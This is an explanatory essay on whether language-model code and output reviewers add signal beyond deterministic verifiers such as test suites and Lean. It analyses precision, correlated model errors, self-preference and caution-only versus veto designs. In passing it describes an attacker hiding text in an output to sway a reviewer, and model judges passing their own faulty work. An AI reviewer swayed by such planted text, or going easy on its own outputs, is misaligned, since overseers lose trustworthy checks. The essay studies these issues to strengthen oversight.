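# Whether model-based reviewers add signal beyond deterministic verifiers when checking AI outputs

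## Two ways of checking an AI output

Checking an AI output means deciding whether something an AI system has produced, such as a piece of code, a data record, a proof or an essay, is fit to use. People used to do this by reading the output, but AI can now write code faster than people can review it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) describes the resulting bottleneck, drawing on 24 interviews and a survey of 2,590 people at one large software company. Machines therefore now do much of the checking, using two kinds of checker. A deterministic verifier is a program that applies fixed rules to an output and always returns the same verdict (pass, fail or, in some systems, undecided) for the same input. A model-based reviewer ("reviewer" for short) is a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, that reads an output,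 and perhaps the evidence for it, and reports defects.

### Programs that apply fixed rules

A test suite is the most familiar verifier. Each test runs the code on one chosen input and compares the result with the answer that the test's author expected. Give a sorting function the list 3, 1, 2, and the test passes if 1, 2, 3 comes back. If every test passes, so does the code. Researchers score code-writing models this way too, and it isn't free: He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Code to Courtroom*, a survey of language models as judges of software, point out how much human work goes into writing thorough tests and setting up somewhere to run them. (Strictly, a test that reads the clock or calls a website can pass on Monday and fail on Tuesday. It only counts as deterministic once somebody pins those things down.)

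A schema validator checks structured data against a schema, which lists the fields a record must have and the kind of value each must hold. An invoice schema might require a total that is a number and a due date that is a date. The validator passes any record that fits, so it would accept a total of 1,000 even if the paper invoice showed 100. Schemas can also constrain what model-based reviewers write. OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK*, a guide for developers, has the model return its comments on a code change in JSON, a text format for labelled fields, under a fixed schema. This lets a script extract the comments and post them next to the code, but it doesn't ensure that they are any good.

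A proof checker is much stricter. It takes a proof written in a formal language and checks that every step follows from axioms or earlier steps by a fixed rule of logic. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long, which no person is going to read, and is written in the language of the proof checker Lean. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported the same day that all 175,187 modules compiled without an error and that nanoda, an independently written checker, accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes.

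### What a pass means

A verifier checks exactly the property its author wrote into it. That property may fall short of what the user wanted, and the verdict doesn't show by how much.

Even Lean has this gap. It can establish that a proof proves the theorem as typed, but not that the typed theorem is the Riemann hypothesis. This is why the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) rests its endorsement on four criteria: experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement; the library compiles; two independent tools confirm that the theorem Alpöge proved is the vetted statement; and several checkers written in different programming languages accept the proof. Programs could do everything except the vetting. That took people who know what the hypothesis means, since the checkers would not have caught a mistake in its definition.

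With a test suite the gap is far wider, because the suite checks only that the program gives the expected answers on the inputs tested. Some things users want are never written as code. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote 80 two-part questions for chatbots in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. One asks for an engaging travel blog post about Hawaii, and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. A few lines of code can check the first letter of each sentence, but nobody has a program that checks whether the post is engaging.

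Language models can have trouble telling rules that a program can check from rules that need judgment. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) reports a test on 73 rules from a working credit agent, in which every model tended to claim that a program could settle rules that in fact needed judgment. Only 24 of the rules needed judgment, so the direction of the error is better established than its size.

A verifier with a bug gives the same wrong verdict every time, so running it again will never expose the bug. Lean's developers guard against such bugs with much more care than most test suites get. Lean relies on one small component, the kernel, to check every proof, and for years people found very few serious bugs in it. In 2026 AI models got very good at finding bugs, and according to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), a short spike of them turned up in the kernel and in other Lean checkers. Lean's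 developers responded by adding more independent checkers (there are now 36), since two programs are unlikely to share a bug, and checkers that have themselves been proved correct.

### Language models that read the output

A verifier's criterion is written in code, while a reviewer's is written in prose, in a prompt. OpenAI's guide, for example, tells the model that it is reviewing another engineer's change and should focus on problems with correctness and performance, among other things. The reviewer also receives the output under review and anything else the designer decides to include. He et al. describe this as a function. Its inputs are the type of evaluation (scoring one item, comparing two or ranking several), the criteria, the item and, optionally, a reference answer. It returns a result and, optionally, an explanation and suggestions for improvement. Because the criteria can be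 any words, a reviewer can try to judge whether an output is "engaging" or "readable", but nobody can be sure which standard it applied.

How well a model reviews an output depends heavily on what it is shown. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to ten maths questions, and in 14 of 20 trials it accepted a wrong answer as right. With a reference solution in the prompt, that fell to 3 of 20. In one case GPT-4 could solve the problem when asked separately, but the wrong answers it was grading misled it. Context also helps in code review. Most early code reviewers saw little more than the diff, the lines that a change adds and removes. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when OpenAI gave it the whole repository and let it run code. Anthropic's own reviewer,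 Code Review, also reads each change in the context of the full codebase, according to its documentation.

A model-based reviewer may produce different reports when given the same input twice. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, normally picking each by a weighted random draw from the likely candidates, so one different draw early on can lead the review to another part of the code. For the same reason, a model that grades an output may give it a different score on the next run, whereas a test suite involves no such draw. GitHub, which hosts code and sells a reviewer as part of its Copilot assistant, makes use of this variation. *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that separate runs of one model can spot different bugs, so Copilot's cheapest tier runs four reviewers and publishes a comment when enough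 of them report the same problem. However, Copilot may then leave out a real bug that only one reviewer spots.

Irrelevant changes also affect a model judge's verdict. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, GPT-4 kept its preference 65% of the time and Claude-v1 24%. Those are old models, and the test was harsh because the answers in each pair were deliberately very similar. But *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), which covers research and coding tasks, still finds substantial noise in the best models' checks, and weaker models remain very sensitive to prompt wording. Taking a majority vote over several runs helps, but each additional run helps less.

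### A function that passes its tests

In an example from *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), a user asks ChatGPT for a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's function works out the file's full path and checks whether that path starts with `/safedir`. Suppose somebody writes two tests, one checking that the function opens `/safedir/notes.txt` and the other that it refuses `/etc/passwd`. The function passes both.

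The path `/safedir-old/salaries.txt` starts with the same eight characters, so the function opens the file even though it is in a different directory. Both tests are accurate, but nobody wrote a third one for this case. The result is a wrong pass, meaning a defective output that the verifier passes. CriticGPT, the reviewer that McAleese and colleagues trained, flagged the risk from directories with similar names and suggested a safer way to compare paths.

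Verifiers also make the opposite error, a wrong fail, in which they fail a sound output. Suppose someone repairs the function, but a new test requires the error message "Access denied" and the function's message is "Permission denied". This is a wrong fail if the user never asked for particular wording.

A reviewer's warning is a caution if it is attached to the output without changing the verdict. A false caution is a caution on a sound output, such as a warning that the repaired function will crash on a missing file when the code that calls it already handles missing files. Pogorelec reports a similar case at GitHub. One reviewer warned that an app could crash when a product was missing, but a file outside the proposed change showed that the app already handled this, which gave Copilot a reason to drop the warning.

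Counting such errors requires checking more than one function. Suppose ChatGPT writes 100 versions, 20 of which are defective, and the tests fail 14 versions, 12 of which are defective. Recall is the share of defective outputs that a check flags, here 12 of 20, or 60%. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are defective, here 12 of 14, or 86%. If a reviewer flags 15 versions, ten of which are defective, its recall is 50% and its precision is 67%.

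Higher recall tends to come with lower precision. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also quibbles and bugs that didn't exist. In GitHub's tests, Copilot's middle tier had the best precision, with 75% of its comments pointing to real issues, while the most expensive tier caught an estimated 67% of the issues, compared with 61% for the middle tier.

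Recall figures for real code deserve some suspicion, because computing recall requires a list of every defect, including those that no check found. *Pramana* (2026) describes a regress in which measuring a reviewer requires ground truth, but test suites supply only part of it because unit tests miss bugs, and finding the rest requires a stronger reviewer that must also be measured. That seems a bit too pessimistic, because people can plant the bugs themselves, as McAleese and colleagues' contractors did, and then they know what there is to find. However, planted bugs differ from the ones models produce unprompted.

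### How model reviewers came into use

Researchers have used one model to check another's work since at least 2021, when they had models rank candidate solutions to maths problems, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). In 2023 Zheng and colleagues made the first systematic study of language models as judges, and found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. In 2024 OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code. Contractors hid subtle bugs in ChatGPT's code and ranked critiques of the result, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT on those rankings. It caught many more planted bugs than experienced contractors who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review, but it also made up more bugs than they did. A count by He and colleagues found one study of models judging software in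 2023, 15 in 2024 and 26 in roughly the first seven months of 2025.

Most of what has followed is products. Trębacz and colleagues write that CriticGPT wasn't suitable for practical use, but by December 2025 its successor was reviewing every pull request (a proposed change to a shared codebase) inside OpenAI, and authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. The title of GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* indicates the scale. When Anthropic launched Code Review in March 2026, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reported that 54% of the company's own pull requests got substantive comments, up from 16%. The tool left approval to people. By November, Anthropic's *Claude Ship* described a suite in which Claude can approve routine changes where a team's written policy allows it, though the company advises starting in a mode where Claude posts its decisions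 but approves nothing.

According to company figures reported in *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026), merged pull requests on Anthropic's Claude Code team more than doubled between June and September, while the share later reverted fell by more than 40%. Automated review was only one part of that team's process. But in Murphy-Hill's survey, developers who used AI review did not report less trouble keeping up with the volume of pull requests. That is only a correlation, and overloaded teams may be the first to adopt AI review.

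Reviewers now have anything from no power to the power to approve. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues for keeping deterministic checks in control and using the model as an adviser. In the strictest version of that idea, the reviewer can attach cautions but cannot change a verdict. How much power a reviewer should have depends partly on which defects it catches, and recall and precision don't show that. Of the 20 defective functions in the example, eight passed the tests. The reviewer's ten correct cautions might all be on the 12 that failed, in which case they add nothing to the test results. Or several might be on the eight that passed, where they would identify defects the tests missed. Does the reviewer's opinion add information once the verdict is known, and what should a system let the reviewer do?

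## What it takes for a reviewer to add signal

A reviewer adds signal if its report changes the probability that the output is sound for somebody who already knows the verdict.

### The definition

Let Y stand for the state of the output (sound or defective), V for the verdict and R for the reviewer's report. The added signal is what information theory calls the conditional mutual information between Y and R, given V:

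I(Y; R | V) = H(Y | V) − H(Y | V, R)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If an output is sound with probability p, the uncertainty about it is −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p), which is 1 bit when p is 50% and only 0.29 bits when p is 95%. H(Y | V) is the average uncertainty that remains after the verdict, and H(Y | V, R) is the average that remains after both the verdict and the report. The difference is zero exactly when, once the verdict is known, the report never changes the probability that the output is sound.

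R is the reviewer's whole report, including the line it points to and the severity it assigns to the problem. Most experiments reduce this to "flagged" or "not flagged", which can lose information but never add any. The formula also ignores the direction of the flags, so a reviewer that flagged only sound outputs would score as high as one that flagged only defective ones, since anyone who knew the pattern could reverse its flags.

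### An invented example

In an invented example, a verifier checks 1,000 outputs. It fails 200, of which 190 are defective, and passes 800, of which 40 are defective. Its verdict removes most of the uncertainty about whether an output is defective, reducing it from 0.78 bits to 0.29 bits per output.

Reviewer B flags exactly the 200 outputs that the verifier failed. Its recall is 83% (190 of 230 defects) and its precision is 95%, but it adds no signal because each flag repeats a result the verifier already gave.

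Reviewer A reads only the passes. It flags 24 of the 40 wrong passes, along with 38 of the 760 sound ones.

| | Defective | Sound | Chance of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier fails | 190 | 10 | 95% |
| Verifier passes, A flags | 24 | 38 | 39% |
| Verifier passes, A doesn't flag | 16 | 722 | 2.2% |

A adds information even though its precision is only 39% and it finds just 10% of all the defects. Going by the verdict alone, every passed output has a 5% chance of being defective. A splits the passed outputs into a small group in which 39% are defective and a large group in which 2.2% are. The uncertainty is 0.96 bits per output in the small group and 0.15 in the large one, for a weighted average of 0.21. A therefore removes about 0.07 of the 0.29 bits of uncertainty about a passed output. Averaged over all 1,000 outputs, including the fails that A never reads, the reduction is 0.06 bits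 per output.

Without a verifier, B's flags would provide 0.49 bits of information per output and A's would provide 0.006. Given the verifier's verdict, B's flags add nothing and A's add 0.06 bits. Scoring two reviewers without the verifier can therefore rank them in the wrong order.

Bits don't measure usefulness, though. Suppose a third reviewer catches none of the bad outputs that the verifier passed, but correctly picks out the ten good outputs among those the verifier failed. This reviewer also adds about 0.06 bits per output. Whether recovering ten good outputs is as useful as catching 24 bad ones depends on what the outputs are for.

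### When a caution is worth following up

Following up a caution pays when

precision × harm avoided > cost of the follow-up

Suppose an engineer's check costs $50. At A's precision of 39%, checking a flag is worth the cost if finding a defect prevents more than about $130 of harm that would otherwise occur. B's flags are 95% precise, but the verifier has already stopped those outputs, so checking them again prevents almost no further harm.

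Precision also depends on how common defects are. A flags 60% of the defective passes and 5% of the sound ones. If those two rates stay fixed while defects become rarer, the false cautions swamp the true ones:

| Share of passes that are defective | Precision of A's cautions | Harm at which a $50 check breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 75% | $70 |
| 5% | 39% | $130 |
| 1% | 11% | $460 |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | $4,200 |

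One consequence is slightly perverse. If somebody improves the test suite, fewer defects get through, and the cautions of an unchanged reviewer become less precise. Another is that precision figures from a benchmark full of planted defects say little about a codebase where most changes are fine. (The rule also leaves out the tendency of people to stop reading cautions that are usually wrong.)

### Why accuracy and recall mislead

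On the 800 passes, A is right on about 746, or 93%. A reviewer that never flags anything is right on about 760, or 95%. When defects are rare, a reviewer can get high overall accuracy by flagging nothing.

A reviewer can reach 100% recall by flagging everything. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested models on runs from a simulated customer-support desk, where an agent looks up orders and issues refunds. The models judged 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones, which were made by planting a single fault in copies of correct runs. A small Llama model flagged 297 of the 300 faulty runs, a recall of 99%, but it also flagged all 100 correct runs.

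Paired discrimination is the share of faulty copies that a reviewer flags minus the share of their correct originals that it flags. A perfect reviewer scores 1, and one that flags faulty and correct runs equally often scores 0. The Llama model scored −0.01.

The measure also exposes judges that flag faulty runs without detecting the fault. Mohammadi gave a larger model only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, and asked it to judge each run. Four of the six kinds of fault, such as issuing a refund without checking eligibility, left the reply unchanged. The model's recall on these faults ranged from 34% to 76% because it flagged a lot of refunds. It cannot have detected the faults, since it read exactly the same text for the faulty copy as for the original, and its paired discrimination was zero. When Mohammadi reran the test on a newer version of the software that serves the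 model, recall on those faults fell to between 20% and 26%, and paired discrimination stayed at zero. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, has since used the same measure on agents that handle health records.

When the larger model saw every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of those faults and none of the 100 correct runs. But with only 100 correct runs, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 3.6%, and if 5% of real runs were faulty, the model's precision could then be as low as 55%.

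Paired discrimination measures a reviewer on its own. To measure the signal a reviewer adds, it has to be computed on the faults that the verifier misses. Mohammadi's data allow this because the test included a rule-based checker, which caught 200 of the 300 faults and raised no false alarms. The step-checking model caught 257 faults, but the rules also caught 198 of those, so the model added 59. In 50 of the 59, the agent had looked up the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy, and in the other nine it had added an invented promise to its reply.

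How much signal a reviewer adds also depends on the verifier it is paired with. Mohammadi later added a rule that requires the tools to be called in a set order, and it caught all 50 of the repeated lookups. With that rule in place, the model's contribution would drop from 59 faults to nine. However, the rule also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the original rules had passed.

### Errors that models share

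Suppose a second reviewer joins A, and it too catches 60% of wrong passes. If its misses had nothing to do with A's, it would catch about ten of the 16 defects that A missed. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for how often two checkers miss the same defect:

both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two reviewers' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and, for reviewers with equal miss rates, 1 if they always coincide. With both miss rates at 40%, a correlation of 0.4 reduces the number of extra defects the second reviewer catches from ten to six. At a correlation of 1, it catches no extra defects, even though its solo score is unchanged.

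The same thing can happen between a reviewer and the model that wrote the output. If a model writes a bug because it has a wrong idea of how some library works, a reviewer with the same wrong idea will read the bug as correct code. If the same model also wrote the tests, the code, the tests and the review could all be based on the same misreading of the task, and the error would go undetected.

Models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different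 companies. The problem looks worse in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model, whereas the correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

Some evidence points the other way. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared open models released from 2024 to 2026 on 25 measures of their text. The distance between models changed significantly on 21 of them and grew on 14. But two reviewers can write in quite different styles and still miss the same bug.

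Answering multiple-choice questions isn't reviewing either, but Kim and colleagues came closer to testing review by using one model's answers as the key for grading the others. That model gave credit for wrong answers that matched its own, so it overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested reviewing directly, with 37 models and nine sets of problems. They measured the gain from review as the share of correct answers among those the reviewer accepted, minus the share among all answers. If a model gets 60% of problems right and 75% of its accepted answers are right, the gain is 15 points. Models gained least from reviewing their own answers and most from review by models of a different family. The more a reviewer's own solutions resembled those of the model it was reviewing, the more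 wrong answers it accepted.

This may be partly because strong models already check their work as they go. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from two older families. A second pass by the same model then mostly repeats an earlier check, which makes it a milder version of Reviewer B.

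### Models that review their own work

A model might also judge an output more leniently because the model wrote it, a bias called self-preference. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, looked for this bias on tasks where a program could determine the right answer. In one test, models judged whether a piece of code would pass given unit tests. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time, but it was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. This was by far the most extreme case, and most of the other judges had ratios between about 1 and 2. On a second benchmark, of simple writing instructions, only two of the 12 judges showed a statistically clear effect.

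Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, are generally sceptical of such findings. A model tends to get a question wrong because it finds the question hard, so it may misjudge anybody's answer to it. To test this, they replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judge was often nearly as lenient, and on average this accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods measured. Most of their judges were older models choosing between two answers, so the result doesn't show that difficulty explains GPT-5's ratio of 20, and Pombal and colleagues did control for difficulty. But other work also points to difficulty as an explanation. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test on advanced mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at spotting errors in its own answers, while all three models tested found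 the weakest model's errors easiest to spot. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed data on models' preference for machine-written text and detected no extra preference for their own.

Whether the reviewer is partial or just ignorant, it misses the author's errors, so this dispute matters less for added signal than it seems. The cause does matter for the remedy. Hiding who wrote the output might help with partiality, but ignorance calls for a more capable reviewer or better evidence.

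### Different models and panels

Using a different company's model as the reviewer may only slightly reduce the errors that both models miss. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, using simple classifiers to read each model's judgment of true and false claims from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that share rose slightly. The benefit was small because about half of the joint misses came from the formula's first term, p₁p₂, which depends only on how often each model is wrong and isn't reduced by choosing a different family.

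In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. The records of the Claude reviews also contain no raw model output, and Song treats them as unverified.

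Capability also seems to matter in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), where a review could lead to changes in the code. Review by Claude Opus 4.7 fixed 26 of GPT-5.5's failing programs and broke five working ones. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Opus's programs, review fixed three and broke 13. Both arrangements pair the same two models, so diversity alone can't explain the difference. On this evidence, it makes sense to prioritize a reviewer's skill over whether it comes from a different model family.

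Adding more reviewers runs into the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. A panel of k judges is equivalent to k / (1 + (k−1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is now the average correlation between their errors. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges of that quality would almost never all be wrong together. People also disagree about some of these items because they are ambiguous, but exams show a similar pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored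 84%, below the best single model's 91%, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98% of the questions.

A vote discards a lone reviewer's objection, whereas a system that only collects cautions can keep it but will also collect more false ones. No system can recover a defect that every reviewer misses. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out that correlations between pairs of models cannot reveal how often all the models fail together, so someone has to count the cases. On one set of maths problems, all 17 models failed on 5.2% of the questions. On a set of graduate-level science questions, at least one of 52 models was right on each of the 130 questions they had all answered.

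## How a reviewer is confined to raising cautions

A reviewer can add signal even if most of its flags are wrong, as Reviewer A did with a precision of 39%. If such a reviewer can only raise cautions, a system can use it without trusting it. The verifier makes the decision, and the system passes the reviewer's findings along with the output to whoever handles it next.

### The combination rule

The verifier gives each output a verdict V, and the reviewer gives it a report R. The system has to turn these into a decision D, which settles what happens to the output, and a list of cautions C. Under the caution-only role,

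D = V

C = the defects that R reports

A fail stays a fail, a pass stays a pass and an undecided output stays undecided, and any of them may carry cautions. Three things follow:

1. The reviewer can create no wrong pass. If D is a pass for a defective output, the verifier had already passed it, since D = V.
2. The reviewer can create no wrong fail, by the same argument with a sound output and a fail.
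3. Deleting the cautions recovers the verifier's verdicts. What remains of each record is D, and D = V.

None of these steps depends on the reviewer being accurate. The invented example has 40 wrong passes and 10 wrong fails whether the reviewer flags the right outputs, all of them or none. Those counts also stay the same if an attacker tricks the reviewer into praising an output by hiding text in it.

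The rule also stops the reviewer from correcting anything. The 24 bad outputs that Reviewer A caught still have a pass, and the cautions do no good until somebody follows them up. The guarantee doesn't cover what people do with a caution. Checking A's 38 false cautions at $50 each costs $1,900, and somebody might break a sound output by trying to fix it. The verifier has to check any edited output again, but it may miss the new bug.

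### Three similar arrangements

| Arrangement | What the reviewer can change | Errors it can add | Errors it can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution-only | Nothing | None | None |
| Veto | Pass to fail | Wrong fails | Wrong passes |
| Deciding undecided cases | Undecided to pass or fail | Wrong passes and wrong fails | None |
| Dismissing alarms | Fail to pass | Wrong passes | Wrong fails |

If Reviewer A had a veto, an output would need approval from both the verifier and the reviewer, so the veto could never let through anything the verifier would have stopped. Wrong passes would drop from 40 to 16, but wrong fails would rise from 10 to 48, because A also flagged 38 sound outputs.

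Some systems ask the reviewer only about outputs that the verifier leaves undecided. For example, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, keep every verdict that their rules reach and send a model only the cases that the rules mark "uncertain". The reviewer can't overturn a pass or a fail, but it does more than raise cautions, because its answer decides the cases it receives and it can wrongly pass or wrongly fail them. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) describes a mediocre judge as harmless if it can only break ties between admissible answers, but an undecided output may not be admissible.

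A reviewer can also be allowed to dismiss the verifier's fails. People usually want this when the verifier is a static analyser, a program that looks for bugs in code without running it, because static analysers raise many false alarms. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) examines 433 alarms from the Chinese technology company Tencent, of which 328 were false. Inspecting an alarm took 10 to 20 minutes on average, so inspecting the false ones alone would take 55 to 109 hours. Methods that combine a model with static analysis removed 94–98% of the false alarms with high recall. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarising earlier work, notes that coding agents can filter out most false security alarms but may also suppress real vulnerabilities.

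Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, measured that risk on 200 alarms about Android kernel drivers, including 40 confirmed bugs. When GPT-5.5 decided which alarms to dismiss, it dismissed 11 to 18 of the 40 bugs, depending on the method. Dismissing an alarm is a much stronger claim than confirming one, because confirming a bug takes only one run of the program that triggers it, while dismissing the alarm asserts that no run could.

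One example shows how a plausible dismissal can be wrong. A driver checks that a 64-bit number is no larger than 16 before using it to fill an array with 16 places. The check looks sufficient, but a certain negative value passes it and then becomes 17 when the program shortens the number to 32 bits. An earlier model-based filter and a manual review had both missed this bug.

In Li and colleagues' system, EVIDENT, the model only writes a small program that sets up the relevant code. A static analyser then tries to prove that the error can't occur there. If the proof fails or the analysis breaks down, the alarm stays. With GPT-5.5, EVIDENT dismissed 102 of the 160 false alarms and none of the bugs. The methods that let GPT-5.5 decide which alarms to dismiss were still 2.0 to 5.5 percentage points more accurate overall, because false alarms outnumbered bugs four to one. Choosing a method on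 accuracy alone would therefore have meant choosing one that hides real bugs.

The model could still cause EVIDENT to miss a bug by writing a setup program that leaves out the inputs that trigger it. EVIDENT's checks catch common mistakes of this kind but don't rule them all out. With only 40 bugs tested, the true miss rate could be as high as 7%.

### A caution that blocks is a veto

Even if a reviewer follows the combination rule exactly, a caution becomes a veto when a later step in the pipeline blocks every output that carries one. The record still shows a pass, but the output doesn't ship, solely because of the reviewer's report. D, the final outcome for the output, then depends on C. A test for this is to hold the verdict fixed, change only the cautions, and see whether the pipeline treats the output differently without a person deciding that it should.

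A team can easily turn a reviewer that only raises cautions into one that blocks merges. Anthropic's code reviewer posts its findings next to the code and also reports to GitHub as a "check", the mechanism that test suites use to block a merge. According to Anthropic's *Code Review*, this check always ends as "neutral", which GitHub counts as a success, so the findings alone can't block a merge. But the check's text also lists the number of findings at each level of severity in machine-readable form, and Anthropic explains how teams can use it to block merges. A team can add a short script that fails any change with an "Important" finding, without changing the reviewer itself.

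People can also turn a caution into a veto. An engineer who reads a caution, agrees with it and rejects the change has made the decision. But if a team rejects every change that carries a caution without reading the caution, the reviewer has a veto that appears in no configuration file. *AgentTrust* (2026) presents a safety layer for AI agents in which the model can do no more to a legitimate action than attach a soft warning, but whether that warning stops the action depends on the person or program that receives it.

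### An adviser with a veto

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, which argues for demoting the model to an adviser, describes a system called PROCTOR. It improves the prompts of AI agents by editing them repeatedly and keeping the edits that help. Four agents share the work:

- The Critic reads failed cases and diagnoses the cause, but may not propose any wording.
- The Optimizer drafts a small edit, but can't test or apply it.
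- The Teacher grades the edit, for instance on whether it states a general rule or merely memorises a case.
- The Orchestrator runs the tests, applies the edits and keeps the records. It is the only one with tools.

Before the Teacher sees an edit, the Orchestrator runs four fixed checks. Two of them limit how many examples and how many changed instructions the edit may contain. Another looks for text that tells the agent to read files or run commands, and the last confirms that the edited prompt still has the right format. Let M be 1 if the edit passes all four checks and T be 1 if the Teacher accepts it. PROCTOR applies the edit only if

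M ∧ T = 1

which means that both have to accept. It then reruns the training cases and keeps the edit only if the pass rate hasn't fallen.

The Teacher can veto edits, although the paper says that it advises and the mechanical checks decide. The paper's description is accurate when an edit fails the checks (M = 0), since the Teacher can't overturn that rejection. But when an edit passes every check and the Teacher objects (M = 1, T = 0), PROCTOR rejects it, so the Teacher can block good edits. A caution-only version of PROCTOR would apply every edit that passes the checks, record the Teacher's objections and judge edits by the test run.

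The veto may still be the better choice here. On a suite of 100 cases, running the tests used about 45 million tokens, while the Critic, Optimizer and Teacher together used about 15,000, so the Teacher can save many tokens by rejecting an edit before it is tested. Rerunning the training cases also can't show whether an edit has memorised them. PROCTOR sets aside other cases to detect this, but only in suites of at least 20 cases. In smaller suites, it relies on the fixed checks and the Teacher.

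### What a veto guarantees

*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) proves a result about vetoes in fact-checking. A panel of three models reads the evidence on a claim and returns one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence or not enough evidence. A small program called a controller then accepts or blocks each "supported" or "refuted" verdict. Controller E accepts the verdict if the panel's average confidence reaches a threshold. For Controller F, another model breaks the claim into parts, and the controller changes the verdict to "conflicting" if the evidence on any part is mixed. It then applies the same threshold as E.

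By the monotonic-veto lemma, every "supported" or "refuted" verdict that F lets through at a given threshold would also get through E at that threshold. This is because F's extra step can only remove such verdicts, and everything after that step is the same in both.

The lemma holds no matter how bad the extra model is, but it provides only half of the caution-only guarantee, because F can block correct verdicts. When Xu used the extra model on its own, accuracy on claims with one-sided evidence fell from 78% to 39%. Adding it to the confidence threshold gave only a modest improvement, which might have been due to chance.

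The paper's main finding suggests that a model can't be relied on to hold back when told to. Across 150 claims with conflicting evidence, the panel picked a side 18.7% of the time, and four newer models tested individually did so 21% to 48% of the time. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but not for patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods, yet the panel answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 96%.

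This happened even though the prompt described the "conflicting" verdict in detail, told the models not to pick a side in such cases and gave three worked examples. When the prompt only named the four verdicts, the newer models picked a side 59% to 64% of the time. In a separate conversation, two of them recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the claims where they had picked a side. The exact rates are uncertain because Xu took the labels from an existing dataset without confirming them independently, but a reviewer allowed to leave a hard case undecided will often decide it anyway.

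### The case for binding verdicts

Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, take the opposite view and require a verifier's verdict to be binding. They consider AI agents that search for an answer step by step and judge their own progress. An agent that is making no progress can ignore advice and continue until its budget runs out. VReAct therefore uses an ordinary program to enforce fixed checks and, optionally, the verdict of a model-based judge. The judge sees only work that has passed the checks, and can veto it. Afoud and Wu don't assume that the judge is reliable, and its authority comes entirely from the program that enforces its verdicts.

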